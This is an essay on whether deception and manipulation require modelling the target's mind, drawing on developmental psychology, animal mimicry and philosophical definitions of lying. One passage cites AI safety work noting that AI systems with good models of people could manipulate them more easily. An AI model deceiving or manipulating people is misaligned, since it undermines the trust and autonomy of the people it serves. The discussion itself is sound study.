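# Whether deception and manipulation require modelling the target's mind

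## What would it mean to deceive someone without modelling their mind?

Deception happens when one party misleads another, usually to its own advantage, and it is not confined to people. A moth whose wings look like bark escapes the bird that would have eaten it. A poker player with a worthless hand bets heavily, and an opponent with a better hand folds. A child with sugar on her chin tells her father that she has not eaten the sweet.

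The moth has no idea of the bird. The child may well be thinking about what her father believes and trying to change it. The poker player may be studying the opponent's face, or just following a policy of betting on a certain share of bad hands. These cases raise the question of whether a deceiver has to represent what its target (the individual whose belief or behaviour it changes) believes, wants or knows. The same question arises for manipulation, which is influence by some route other than open appeal to good reasons. Much of the disagreement comes from the words "model" and "require", which each have several meanings.

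### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone uses it when they see a woman rummaging in her purse and think "she wants her phone and believes it's in there". The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term to psychology in a 1978 article on whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), they called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and have to be inferred.

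Three philosophers who commented on the article, Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, saw a difficulty in testing for this. If two animals both know that food lies under a bucket, one can use its own knowledge of where the food is to predict that the other will go there, without thinking about the other's mind. A fair test therefore needs a case in which the two animals' minds differ, such as when one has a false belief.

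The false-belief task tests whether someone can predict the action of a person whose belief about the world is wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child who has been watching where Sally will look for the ball. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the ball. A child who answers "the box" has predicted Sally's action from where the ball is rather than from where Sally thinks it is.

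A wrong answer might mean only that the story is hard to follow. The Transmitter's article *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes a control for this, which Debbie Zaitchik introduced in 1990. Sally takes a Polaroid photograph of the ball in the basket before Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. This question is about as difficult, but it concerns an outdated photograph rather than anyone's thoughts.

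Children usually begin to pass false-belief tests at about four. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 591 test conditions from 178 studies. At two and a half, children were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. They reached even odds at about 44 months and were right roughly three times in four at 56 months. Up to 41 months they did worse than chance, because they consistently expected the person to look where the object really was instead of guessing. The odds of a right answer nearly doubled when someone in the story moved the object to trick its owner, but this helped younger and older children about equally. That counts against the idea that three-year-olds already understand false beliefs and fail only because of how the experimenter tells the story.

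Some researchers hold, based on where infants look, that infants follow false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. Recent results count against this. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tracked the gaze of 521 toddlers and 703 adults as they watched an agent who either knew or did not know something relevant. The adults' anticipatory looks differed between the two cases, but the toddlers' did not, at least not in the way the researchers had predicted, even though telling knowledge from ignorance should be easier than following a false belief. It remains unclear whether the toddlers lacked the understanding or the test failed to detect it.

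First-order attribution is thinking about what another person believes, such as Sally's belief about the ball. Second-order attribution is thinking about what another person believes about someone's beliefs, as when David thinks that Mary believes that John knows where the chocolate is. Children take one to three years longer to pass second-order tasks than first-order ones, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*. The gap is wide at age five. In the experiment behind *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers*, 32 of 42 children passed a first-order task, but only 5 of 41 passed a second-order one.

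### Five ways to hide food from a rival

Theory of mind is thus not a single ability that a deceiver either has or lacks. A case from the 1970s shows how little a deceptive act reveals about the thinking behind it. *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) retells what happened between two chimpanzees in a group that Emil Menzel studied in a one-acre field cage. Whenever Belle uncovered hidden food, the dominant Rock would race over and take it all. Belle began to approach the food more slowly. She may have been thinking about what Rock knew, or she may have learned that she lost the food when she hurried.

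Suppose an animal puts its food behind a rock and a stronger rival fails to find it. The animal may have no model of the rival, and may carry all its food behind the nearest rock, whether or not a rival is there, because its ancestors that did so lost less food. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell ranked animal deception in four levels, with inflexible cases like this at the bottom. Courtland (2015), in *Detecting Animal Deception*, summarises such an animal's programme as "always do p". Nothing the target does changes that programme during the animal's life.

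Or the hider may have a behaviour rule, a learned or inherited link from an observable cue to an action, which refers to no mental state: if a bigger animal is in view, take the food behind a rock. An animal could learn this rule by losing a few meals. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an experiment, published by Woodruff and Premack in 1979, in which chimpanzees watched food go into one of two containers, both out of reach. A trainer dressed in green would share any food he found, while a trainer dressed in white would keep it. The chimpanzees learned to point to the full container for the green trainer and to the empty one for the white. This looks like lying, but pointing to the empty container had worked before whenever the trainer wore white, and an animal that had learned only this would have behaved in the same way.

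A hider with a better grasp of its rival tracks what the rival can see, or has seen and therefore knows. It picks the rock that blocks this particular rival's view, and it treats a rival that watched the food go in differently from one that has just arrived. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues in 2000, subordinate chimpanzees went more often for food that a barrier hid from a dominant animal than for food in the open. Sceptics reply that the direction of a rival's gaze is itself an observable cue. Tracking what a rival sees and knows is enough for plain concealment, which can leave the rival ignorant of the food without giving it a false belief.

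To plant a false belief on purpose, the hider must understand that others can hold one. It might let the rival watch it put food behind one rock, then move the food while the rival is away, expecting the rival to search the old place. Or it might pretend to bury food in one spot so that the rival will think it is there. Such cases make up the highest of Mitchell's four levels, which Courtland considers the only one that presupposes a theory of mind. Children also come to understand ignorance before false belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports this order for North America and Europe, and in China, Japan and Singapore children understand knowledge even earlier.

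Now let the rival grow suspicious. It gives up looking for food and watches the hider, on the assumption that the hider knows where the food is. A hider that understands this has to manage what the rival thinks about the hider's own knowledge. It might search busily in all the wrong places, so that the rival takes it to be ignorant too. That is second-order attribution. (Dennett's scale, common in the literature on animals, counts one higher: a creature with beliefs about another's beliefs is already a "second-order intentional system", although it makes only first-order attributions.)

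Some of the boundaries between these grades are not sharp. Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly have proposed a "minimal theory of mind", in which an animal keeps a record of where another last encountered an object and expects it to act accordingly. Such an animal would predict that Sally will go to the basket, even without a concept of belief, and so could exploit a rival's outdated information. But it could not attribute to the rival a belief in food that had never existed, or make second-order attributions.

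### Telling a rule from a model

If the same act can come from a rule or from a model of the target's mind, how do the two differ? Josef Perner has written out a behaviour rule that passes the false-belief task without mentioning belief. Roughly, a person who looks while an object is put in one place, but not while it is moved to another, will go to the first place.

Andrew Whiten argues, in an account that Heyes sets out and then criticises, that a model of another's mind works as a hub between signs and responses. A chimpanzee might see any of three signs that a rival knows where food is: the rival hid it, watched another animal hide it, or watched another animal glance at the spot. The chimpanzee might respond in three ways: give up the race for the food, not bother to act as if the spot were empty, or, if the other animal is a friend, not bother to call. If it has only rules, it needs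 a separate link from each sign to each response, nine in all. If it represents "the other knows", it needs six: three from the signs to that representation and three from the representation to the responses. When it meets a fourth sign, it needs only one new link to connect that sign to all three responses.

This would make new situations the natural test. Heyes objects that success in them shows less than it seems to. The new sign may resemble an old one closely enough to set off the old response, or the animal may often have met the two signs together, so that one calls up the other, as happens with rats in conditioning experiments. Heyes also criticises those who explain results by behaviour rules, since anyone can invent a rule to fit a result and most of the rules in the literature have no evidence behind them. A single success in a new situation is therefore weak evidence of a model.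 Success across many situations that have little in common is better evidence, because without a model the animal would need a separate rule and history of learning for each.

### Whose model?

In the cases so far, any model of the target's mind was the deceiver's own, but it can also belong to whoever made or taught the deceiver. A wooden decoy has no model of a duck's mind, but the hunter who carved it knows something about what ducks will mistake for a duck. Similarly, if a father teaches a three-year-old to tell callers that Mummy is in the bath when she isn't, the callers form a false belief, though the child may not understand why the sentence works.

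Natural selection can produce deception even though it has no mind. Birds ate the moths they noticed and the moths they overlooked bred, so over many generations the moths' wings came to match very closely what birds fail to notice. Nothing at any stage represented what a bird sees or thinks. Courtland reports Mitchell's point that the target has no influence on the individual deceiver but does influence which deceivers make up the next generations. Trial and error within one lifetime can produce deception in a similar way. "Without a model" may therefore mean that the deceiver has none or, much more strongly, that there was none anywhere in the history that produced the deception.

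### Four senses of "require"

The claim that deception requires a model of the target's mind may be a claim about what the word "deception" means. If deceiving someone means acting in order to give them a false belief, then a creature with no notion of belief cannot deceive, and no experiment could show otherwise. We would then need another word for what the moth does. Other definitions don't refer to the deceiver's mind. Mitchell's, which Šekrst quotes, requires only that the target respond to a sign as it normally should, that the sign be false this time, and that the sender benefit.

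It may instead be the causal claim that nothing succeeds in misleading a target without representing the target's mind. One clear counterexample would refute that, and on a definition like Mitchell's, the moth is one.

A more cautious position is that a moth can deceive without modelling its target's mind, but flexible or first-time deception requires a model. This is worth taking seriously because a learned rule repeats what has worked before, so it can't by itself explain how someone succeeds with a trick nobody has tried. Their success must depend on something else, whether a model, a resemblance to an older case, or luck.

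Finally, modelling the target's mind may help a deceiver without being necessary. Evidence for this would have to show that those who understand beliefs better deceive more often or are caught less often. A deceiver that succeeds without such a model would not disprove the claim.

An argument for one of these claims can easily be mistaken for an argument for another. Suppose a child who fails the Sally and Anne test fools her father about the sweet. Her success shows that not every deception requires a grasp of false belief. She may still have understood that her father did not see her eat it, and she might deceive him better in a year's time. How sophisticated the model is therefore matters as much as the sense of "require". For example, flexible hiding might depend on tracking what a rival has seen but not on understanding that the rival can be wrong.

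In AI safety, Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) calls for more work on advanced AI systems that do not model people, partly because a good psychological model of people makes manipulation "much easier". A system without such a model could not deceive anyone if deception requires one, but it might still deceive, though less well, if the model is only useful.

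## Does deceiving, lying or manipulating imply an intention about someone's beliefs?

Philosophers and biologists define deception differently, and five cases bring out the differences.

A stick insect looks so much like a twig that a bird overlooks it. Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects a talk about C. S. Lewis. A man who is late for work blames the traffic, as he always does. The excuse is false, but it has always ended the questions, and he no longer thinks about whether people believe it. A student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he did not. He knows that the dean knows he cheated, but the dean punishes only students who confess. A call-centre worker reads customers a scripted line, "there are only three left at this price", without knowing or caring whether it is true. The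 manager who wrote the script knows that it is false.

### An intention about a belief

James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, because it implies that a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. It also implies that Steffi, in one of Mahon's examples, deceives Paul when she unintentionally gives him a false belief. Many philosophers prefer to say that she misled him, and use "deceive" only for intentional acts. Others, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, accept that people can deceive unintentionally.

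The word "intentionally" makes the traditional definition of deception depend on what the deceiver wants the target to believe. Kant imagined someone packing a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. This person intends the thief to believe that the house will be empty. Someone who packed only because thieves had tended to turn up after earlier packings would have no such intention, and so would not be deceiving the thief on that definition, even if the bag fooled him completely. First-order attribution is therefore part of the concept. The stick insect can't meet this requirement, though it is a modest one, since the deceiver doesn't have to know how people form beliefs or be good at guessing them.

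Several amendments to the original definition still require the intention. Mahon himself has proposed that the deceiver must work through evidence, so someone who makes Ben believe in vampires by writing a bogus book about English vampires has deceived him, but someone who does it by operating on his brain has not. Thomas Carson thinks the deceiver need not believe the statement is false, as long as they don't believe it is true. Someone who has no idea what state a bridge is in, but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, therefore deceives her if it is dangerous. The worker reading the sales script doesn't believe the line is false, so she can't be deceiving anyone under the original definition, but under Carson's she is if she means customers to believe it. If she is only reading out what is in front of her, the manager is the only deceiver under either definition.

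Lying is traditionally defined as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A lie need not work, or even be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is elsewhere, but the guards find him in the cemetery. The prisoner lied, but he did not deceive the guards about where the man was. People can also deceive by telling the truth. In an old joke that Mahon retells, Pavel truthfully says that he is going to Pinsk, and the suspicious Trofim accuses him of saying so to make Trofim believe he is going to Minsk.

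Some definitions of lying require more than a thought about what the hearer believes. One, which draws on Bernard Williams, requires the liar to intend that the hearer believe that the liar believes the statement. That is second-order attribution, and Chisholm and Feehan add a further layer about what the hearer may think the speaker is trying to achieve. Since most five-year-olds fail second-order tasks, these definitions, taken strictly, would mean that few five-year-olds can lie. Either the definitions are too demanding or the tasks are harder than the thinking that a lie requires.

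### Lies that nobody is meant to believe

Carson, who gives the example of the student in the dean's office, also describes a witness who testifies falsely because he fears the defendant, although the evidence is overwhelming and he does not want anyone to believe him. If these two are lying, then lying does not require an intention to deceive. Carson proposes instead that liars make a false statement they don't believe, in a setting where making it amounts to promising that it is true. Roy Sorensen defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". A statement counts as an assertion only if somebody might believe it when they had nothing else to go on. A maestro's servant meets this condition when he tells an unwanted caller, who can hear the piano over the telephone, that he is only dusting the keys.

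Defenders of the traditional definition disagree about how to answer these cases. Some say that the student and the witness are trying to deceive after all. Jennifer Lackey makes the weaker claim that they are being deceptive because they conceal something. Others say that neither is lying. On this view, a witness in fear of his life is not really asserting anything, and similar doubts apply to the student. Carson holds that it makes no sense to guarantee a statement without inviting people to believe it, but the student invites no belief because he thinks the dean already knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the student may therefore not be lying by Carson's own definition. Sorensen's definition avoids this problem, but Carson objects that Sorensen does not define assertion precisely.

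Whether or not he is lying, Carson's "hard-boiled" student, who may enjoy the thought that the dean knows he is guilty, has a detailed picture of the dean's mind but is not trying to change it. Another student might have heard that those who deny everything go free, and deny everything without considering what the dean believes. Sorensen counts both as lying, although the second student needs only a behaviour rule.

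### Putting benefit in place of intention

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis explain how many biologists define deception without referring to intentions, since they cannot ask what a firefly intends. The traditional definition used the intention to distinguish deception from accidents. A benefit to the sender can also distinguish them, because if senders gain by misleading others, something such as natural selection will keep the misleading signal in use. Fallis and Lewis also think the traditional definition is too narrow for people. A large bet in poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can raise enough doubt to make the opponent fold.

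William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's 2005 definition is of this kind. It says that deception occurs when a receiver registers something from a signaller and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant that X is true, but X is false. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that almost any signal could meet this definition. Running away would be an appropriate response to an alarm call if the call meant that a 4x4 full of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers does not make the call deceptive. The definition also counts the student's denial as deceptive, although the dean believes nothing false. Letting the student off benefits him and would be appropriate if he had not cheated, but he did cheat.

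Brian Skyrms (2010) looks instead at what a signal does to probabilities. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

which is positive if the signal makes that state more probable and negative if it makes it less so. A signal carries misinformation if it makes the actual state less probable or some other state more probable. It is deceptive if, in addition, senders use it systematically and gain by it at the receiver's expense. The probabilities are those that hold given the signals the receiver has had. They need not be anyone's degrees of belief, and Skyrms wants the theory to cover even bacteria.

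Fallis and Lewis discuss one of Skyrms's games, which they present as a story about mating. Females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, with equal probability, and a male has to choose where to mate. Terrestrial and amphibious females give one signal and aquatic females another. When an amphibious female signals, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2, which is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, of misinformation. The male takes her to the beach, where her payoff is 10 and his is 8. If he had known she was amphibious, he would have chosen the water, where her payoff would have been 2 and his 10. By Skyrms's definition she has deceived him. Yet he has learned only that she is either terrestrial or amphibious, which is true. Fallis and Lewis conclude that Skyrms counts signals as misleading when they are not.

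Their own proposal, as Birch reports it, is that a deceptive signal benefits the sender by making the receiver's probabilities less accurate. On this proposal, the amphibious female is not deceptive, but neither is one of the standard examples of animal deception. Predatory females of the firefly genus *Photuris* answer the flashes of *Photinus* males as a *Photinus* female would, and eat the males that come. Suppose a male starts with equal probabilities for an empty meadow, a mate and a predator. The flash rules out the empty meadow, so his probability for a predator, which is the truth, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. His probabilities become more accurate even though the flash leads him to be eaten. A later paper by Fallis and Lewis, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, addresses this problem with a new account of a signal's content, on which the mimic does mislead the male.

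### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, leave costs and benefits out of the definition of deception. People tell white lies for the hearer's good, sometimes at their own expense. In an experiment by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy, some participants were willing to tell a lie that cost them a little and helped someone else a great deal. People can also recognise deception without calculating the target's losses. Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo, hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, it was deceptive, whether or not Nikkie would have gained by attacking.

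Something is deceptive, on their definition, if its function is to cause a "misinformative state" in the target and it does cause one. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Similarly, stick insects have their shape because it misled predators. The function of a tool or a sentence comes from the intention of its maker or speaker, so the definition covers lies but not mistakes. A capuchin monkey that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms the others when it calls, but that is not why capuchins have alarm calls. Likewise, Steffi did not mention the talk in order to misinform Paul. An intention to mislead is therefore one way an act can get a misleading function, and natural selection is another.

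Birch objects that this account now depends on what a misinformative state is. If it is a false belief, animals without beliefs cannot be deceived. If it is misinformation in Skyrms's sense, the problem with the amphibious female returns, because a sender with fewer signals than situations must use one signal for two situations, and each time it does, it raises the probability of the wrong one.

Birch's alternative does not require false content. A signal is deceptive if it gets the receiver to do something that the receiver does only because it is beneficial in a different situation, one that the signal makes more probable. Sending the signal must also be part of a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of this response. *Photinus* males fly towards the predator's flash only because flying towards such flashes has led to mates. With an honest but ambiguous signal,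 the response exists because it benefits the receiver in both situations. The definition does not require the target to be harmed. Adult pied babblers, birds of the southern African savannah, give a "purr call" when they bring food, and the young learn to come to it. After an alarm, adults give the same call without any food, which draws the fledglings away from the predator. Birch regards this as a natural counterpart of the white lie, which biologists would be led to overlook if the definition required harm.

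Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply by making the misinformative state more precise. A deceptive trait now has the function of producing in the target the same representation that some model would produce, except that the representation is false, and it does this by partly copying the model. The stick insect copies a twig, and a lie copies what an honest speaker would say, even if nobody has said that sentence before. A signal that merely leaves something out no longer counts as deceptive. The target must be able to represent the world in some minimal way, which makes bacteria a doubtful case. The definition therefore requires the target to have a mind of sorts, but the deceiver doesn't need to have one, let alone think about anyone else's.

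*A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić, 2025) extends the functional definition, illustrated so far mostly with animals, to people who mislead others without intending to. It separates the function of a behaviour from its result. When a hognose snake plays dead, the function is to mislead the predator, and the result is that the predator goes away. An organism deceives if its behaviour brings about a certain result in a given context by misleading, has misleading as its function in that context, and for that reason contributes to misleading someone. The deceiver may know only about the result. Some women in Renaissance Venice used an extract of belladonna to widen their pupils, which people found beautiful. Pupils widen when someone looks at a person they find sexually attractive, so, according to Krstić, the women gave a false impression of being attracted and looked more beautiful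 because of it. They could not have intended to give that impression, since nobody knew then that attraction widens the pupils. The example depends on this explanation of the women's beauty being correct, because the belladonna misled nobody if wide pupils are simply pleasing to look at.

Krstić uses the same definition to remove a puzzle about self-deception. If deceiving must be intentional, people who deceive themselves have to carry out a plan while hiding it from themselves, and at some point believe both a statement and its opposite. Alfred Mele avoids this by treating self-deception as misreading the evidence under the influence of a wish, but Krstić objects that a misreading is a mistake, not deception. Krstić holds that people deceive themselves when a desire, an emotion, an interest or an unconscious strategy sets off behaviour whose function is to mislead, and that behaviour misleads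 them. For example, someone who is bad at his job may blame his boss after every failure and notice that this calms him, without realising that it does so by misleading him.

The late man's excuse is similar, except that it misleads other people. He knows that it ends the questions and has stopped thinking about why. It is deceptive in Krstić's sense only if it has lasted because people believed it, rather than because they were too polite to ask more. That is often hard to establish for one person's habit, and a weakness of functional definitions is that the answer depends on a history that may be unrecorded.

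### Manipulation and carelessness

The definition of manipulation is more disputed. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), argues that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that the manipulator thinks should govern them. On this view, someone who stirs up a friend's jealousy is manipulating him if they know there is no cause for it, but not if they sincerely think there is. This account requires more of manipulators than the traditional definition requires of deceivers, because manipulators need a view of both what the target feels and what the target should feel.

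Not everyone accepts that manipulators need such a plan. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who have neglected her. The presents make them feel guilty, though she would sincerely deny that this was the point. Michael Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) drops the requirement that manipulators intend to lead anyone astray. On Klenk's account, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and they choose their method without caring whether it shows that person a good reason to do so. They may want only to change the person's behaviour. The call-centre worker therefore manipulates customers if she wants them to buy and reads out whatever makes them buy, regardless of what she thinks is going on in their heads.

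Klenk's account still requires an aim, so the stick insect does not manipulate the bird, and a worker who only wants to reach the end of her shift may not be manipulating anyone either. The account may also be too broad. A host who dims the lights to relax the guests chooses that method for its effect, not because it gives them reasons to relax, and few people would call that manipulation.

The table applies the main definitions to the five cases. "Manager only" means the definition covers the manager who wrote the script but not the worker who reads it out without thinking about what the customer will believe.

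| Definition | Stick insect | Steffi's remark | Habitual excuse | Student's denial | Sales script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving: traditional | No | No | No | No | Manager only |
| Deceiving: Searcy and Nowicki | Yes, if its shape counts as a signal | Only if she gains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving: Skyrms | Yes, if its shape counts as a signal | No | Yes, if the employer loses by it | No | Yes, if the customer loses by it |
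| Deceiving: functional | Yes | No | Yes, if it lasts because it misleads | No | Yes |
| Deceiving: strategic exploitation | Not covered (signals only) | No | Yes, if it lasts because it misleads | No | Yes |
| Lying: traditional | No | No | No | No | Manager only |
| Lying: asserting what one does not believe | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reading aloud is asserting |
| Manipulating: intention to lead astray | No | No | No | No | Manager only |
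| Manipulating: carelessness about reasons | No | No | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if the worker wants the sale |

A defender of the traditional definition might dispute the "No" under the habitual excuse. Drivers change gear on purpose without thinking about it, and the man may likewise still intend his boss to believe him. He probably did intend it the first time. But if an intention can be inactive in this way, calling his act intentional doesn't show that any thought about his boss's beliefs influences him when he speaks.

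### What a definition can settle

People can agree on all the facts about stick insects and birds and still disagree about whether the insect deceives the bird, because they define deception differently. Which definition to use depends on what the word is for. Birch judges definitions by whether they lead biologists to productive research, while someone deciding whether to blame a person has good reason to care about intentions.

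We can't learn which abilities cause the harm from a definition. Under the traditional definition, only those who think about beliefs can deceive, but others may still affect what people believe. A customer who overpays because of a sales script loses the same amount whether the worker deceived her or merely read the script aloud. To find out whether an ability matters, we would have to remove it and see whether people still ended up with false beliefs. Suppose a man who falsely blames traffic for being late lost all idea of what his boss thinks. His excuse would probably still work as long as she asked the usual question, but it might fail on a morning when she had driven the same road and seen that it was empty.

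## How do mimicry, camouflage and exaggerated signals deceive?

A bird that hunts insects can't test each one for poison before it bites. It judges by appearance, and it often does well to avoid insects with yellow and black stripes, because many of them sting. Similarly, a male firefly flies towards a flash with the right timing because such flashes usually come from a female of his own species. Cues like these are easy to check and usually reliable, so an animal that acts on them does better than one that waits for proof. But anything that can produce the cue without what normally goes with it can deceive that animal.

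Hoverflies deceive birds with stripes like a wasp's. They are Batesian mimics, harmless species that resemble a toxic or dangerous one. Biologists call the species being copied the "model", a term unrelated to mental models.

### When avoiding a warning pattern stops paying

How well a mimic does depends on how often its pattern is false. Suppose a bird gains 1 unit from eating a mimic and loses 4 from eating a toxic model. If a share *m* of the insects with the pattern are mimics, attacking one of them brings, on average,

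m × 1 − (1 − m) × 4 = 5m − 4

The bird loses an average of 3 units per attack when a fifth of the insects are mimics, and 1.5 when half are. Attacking becomes worthwhile only when mimics make up more than four fifths. If eating a mimic brings a gain G and attacking a model brings a loss L, the break-even share of mimics is L / (G + L), so a more harmful model can protect a larger proportion of mimics. With a loss of 20 units instead of 4, the break-even share is about 95 per cent.

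A bird that knew exactly what share of striped insects were mimics would leave every mimic alone below the break-even point and attack every one above it, but real birds have to learn by eating. A hypothetical bird eats striped insects until it gets a toxic one, leaves the next ten alone and then tries again. If a fifth of the striped insects are mimics, the bird on average eats a quarter of a mimic before each toxic insect and skips two afterwards, so it eats one in nine of the mimics it meets. If four fifths are mimics, it eats four and skips eight, so it eats one in three. The mimics look the same in both cases, but each one's risk of being eaten is three times as high when mimics are common.

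Biologists call this negative frequency dependence. *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms* (2026) explains how it can leave a species with both mimics and non-mimics. The mimetic form spreads while it is rare and stops spreading once mimics do no better than non-mimics. According to *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (2020), having too many mimics also favours predators that can tell them from the models.

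The same arithmetic helps to explain how mimics that are poor copies survive, as many are. Suppose blurred stripes are four times as common among mimics as among models. The odds that a blurred insect is a mimic are then 4 × m / (1 − m), and attacking it is worthwhile if those odds exceed L / G. With a loss of 4 units, a blurred insect loses its protection when half of all striped insects are mimics, rather than the four fifths that applies to perfect copies. With a loss of 20, it keeps its protection until the share reaches 83 per cent. A poor copy of a very dangerous animal can therefore do well. Pike and Burman (2023) tested this idea in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics* by asking people to tell artificial "models" from "mimics". Those who attacked a model got either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration, and the results fitted the prediction that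 more unpleasant models let poorer mimics survive.

Predators can also taste their prey, which gives them better evidence than colour. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (2022) concerns birds that taste an insect before deciding whether to swallow it, which is worthwhile when the insect's pattern has become unreliable.

A mimic's safety depends on how common mimics are, how harmful the model species are and how closely predators look. These calculations don't include anything the mimic knows. It can't find out any of these things, and knowing them wouldn't help because it can't change its markings.

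### Camouflage

A camouflaged animal looks like something that does not interest its target, such as bark or a twig. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released marked pale and dark peppered moths in English woods and later trapped the survivors. In a soot-blackened wood near Birmingham he recaptured about twice as large a share of the dark moths as of the pale ones, and in an unpolluted wood in Dorset the result was reversed.

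Camouflage that looks convincing to people does not always work on predators. *Field Experiments On the Adaptive Significance of Avian Eggshell Pigmentation* lists Kettlewell among many who have shown that camouflage helps animals survive, but it also reports several failures with the eggs of ground-nesting birds. Herring gulls robbed artificial nests of speckled and plain eggs equally often, and spots on model lapwing eggs made no difference to carrion crows. Speckles can protect an egg only from a predator that searches by looking for eggs. A gull that finds nests by watching where the parents land, for example, would take speckled eggs as readily as plain ones.

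### Lures of light and scent

Other deceivers attract their targets. In the early 1960s James Lloyd walked around at night flashing a torch in the rhythm of male *Photinus* fireflies, hoping that females would answer. Lloyd (1965), in *Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris*, reports that on five occasions predatory *Photuris* females answered, with timing that made them hard to tell from *Photinus* females. One in Virginia replied after 5.5 seconds, the delay of a female *Photinus ignitus*, and another in Illinois replied after 2.2 seconds, the delay of a female *Photinus pyralis*. In Florida, Lloyd watched a third answer twelve passing males in half an hour. All of them came at least part of the way towards her, and she caught the last.

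The predatory female also dimmed her flashes as the males came closer, which looks deliberate. But the predators answered Lloyd's torch as they would have answered a male, so the pattern of flashes was enough to set off their response. Lloyd then attracted several *Photinus* males by using the torch to copy one predator's reply.

The predator's own condition also affects which flashes she answers. Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues (2022), in *Photuris lugubris Female Fireflies Hunt Males of the Synchronous Firefly Photinus palaciosi*, describe an experiment in which virgin females of one *Photuris* species answered artificial flashes like those of their own males and ignored those like their prey's. After mating, they did the reverse. A change of state caused by mating would explain this without any new understanding of the prey. Virgin females will still eat *Photinus* males placed within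 reach. Maquitico, Vergara and colleagues also point out that a predator may not need to copy her prey's signals. If the males respond to a wide range of flashes, she could use the reply she gives to males of her own species.

Female *Photuris lugubris* fireflies attract males of other species by imitating the flashes of their females, but they catch few of them. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* (Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) reports 92 observations of these females hunting in a Mexican forest. The more often a female exchanged flashes with males, the more of them came within five centimetres of her, but only nine observations ended in a capture, all on the female's first attack of the night. The males often hovered within a metre of her for several minutes, exchanging flashes but coming no closer, whereas they fly straight to females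 of their own species. Some dropped out of reach when she attacked. The flashes may therefore be good enough to bring a male near, where he can pick up other cues. *Photuris* females are much larger than the females they imitate, and the researchers suggest that they partly hide their lanterns against a leaf to conceal their size.

Bolas spiders, which catch moths with a sticky ball on a thread, lure them by imitating the scent of female moths. Stowe, Tumlinson and Heath (1987), in *Chemical mimicry*, found three compounds from female moths' sex pheromones in the air around hunting spiders. About 90 per cent of the moths these spiders catch are males of the species whose scent the spiders imitate, according to *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (2023).

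The bolas spider *Mastophora hutchinsoni* catches two kinds of moth that use different pheromones. The bristly cutworm flies early in the night and the smoky tetanolita flies late, and the cutworm's pheromone puts the tetanolita off. In *Aggressive chemical mimicry of moth pheromones by a bolas spider*, Haynes, Gemeno and colleagues (2002) tested whether the spider switches scents during the night by shifting the moths' cycle of light and dark so that each species flew at the wrong time. The spiders still attracted both, so they make both scents all night. But they release less and less of the cutworm's, which should make them more attractive to the tetanolita by the time it is flying. To do this, the spider needs only a gland whose output falls as the night goes on, although a person who did the same would seem to be planning around the two moths' habits.

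The Australian spotted predatory katydid, a relative of the crickets, is more versatile. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (2009) describes how it lures male cicadas of many species by imitating the sounds their females make in reply. The katydid could have a separate response for each species, or it could follow a rule that works for many of them, such as clicking whenever the male's song reaches a certain kind of pause. As with hidden food, success in many situations is evidence that an animal models its target's mind only if no simple rule covers them all.

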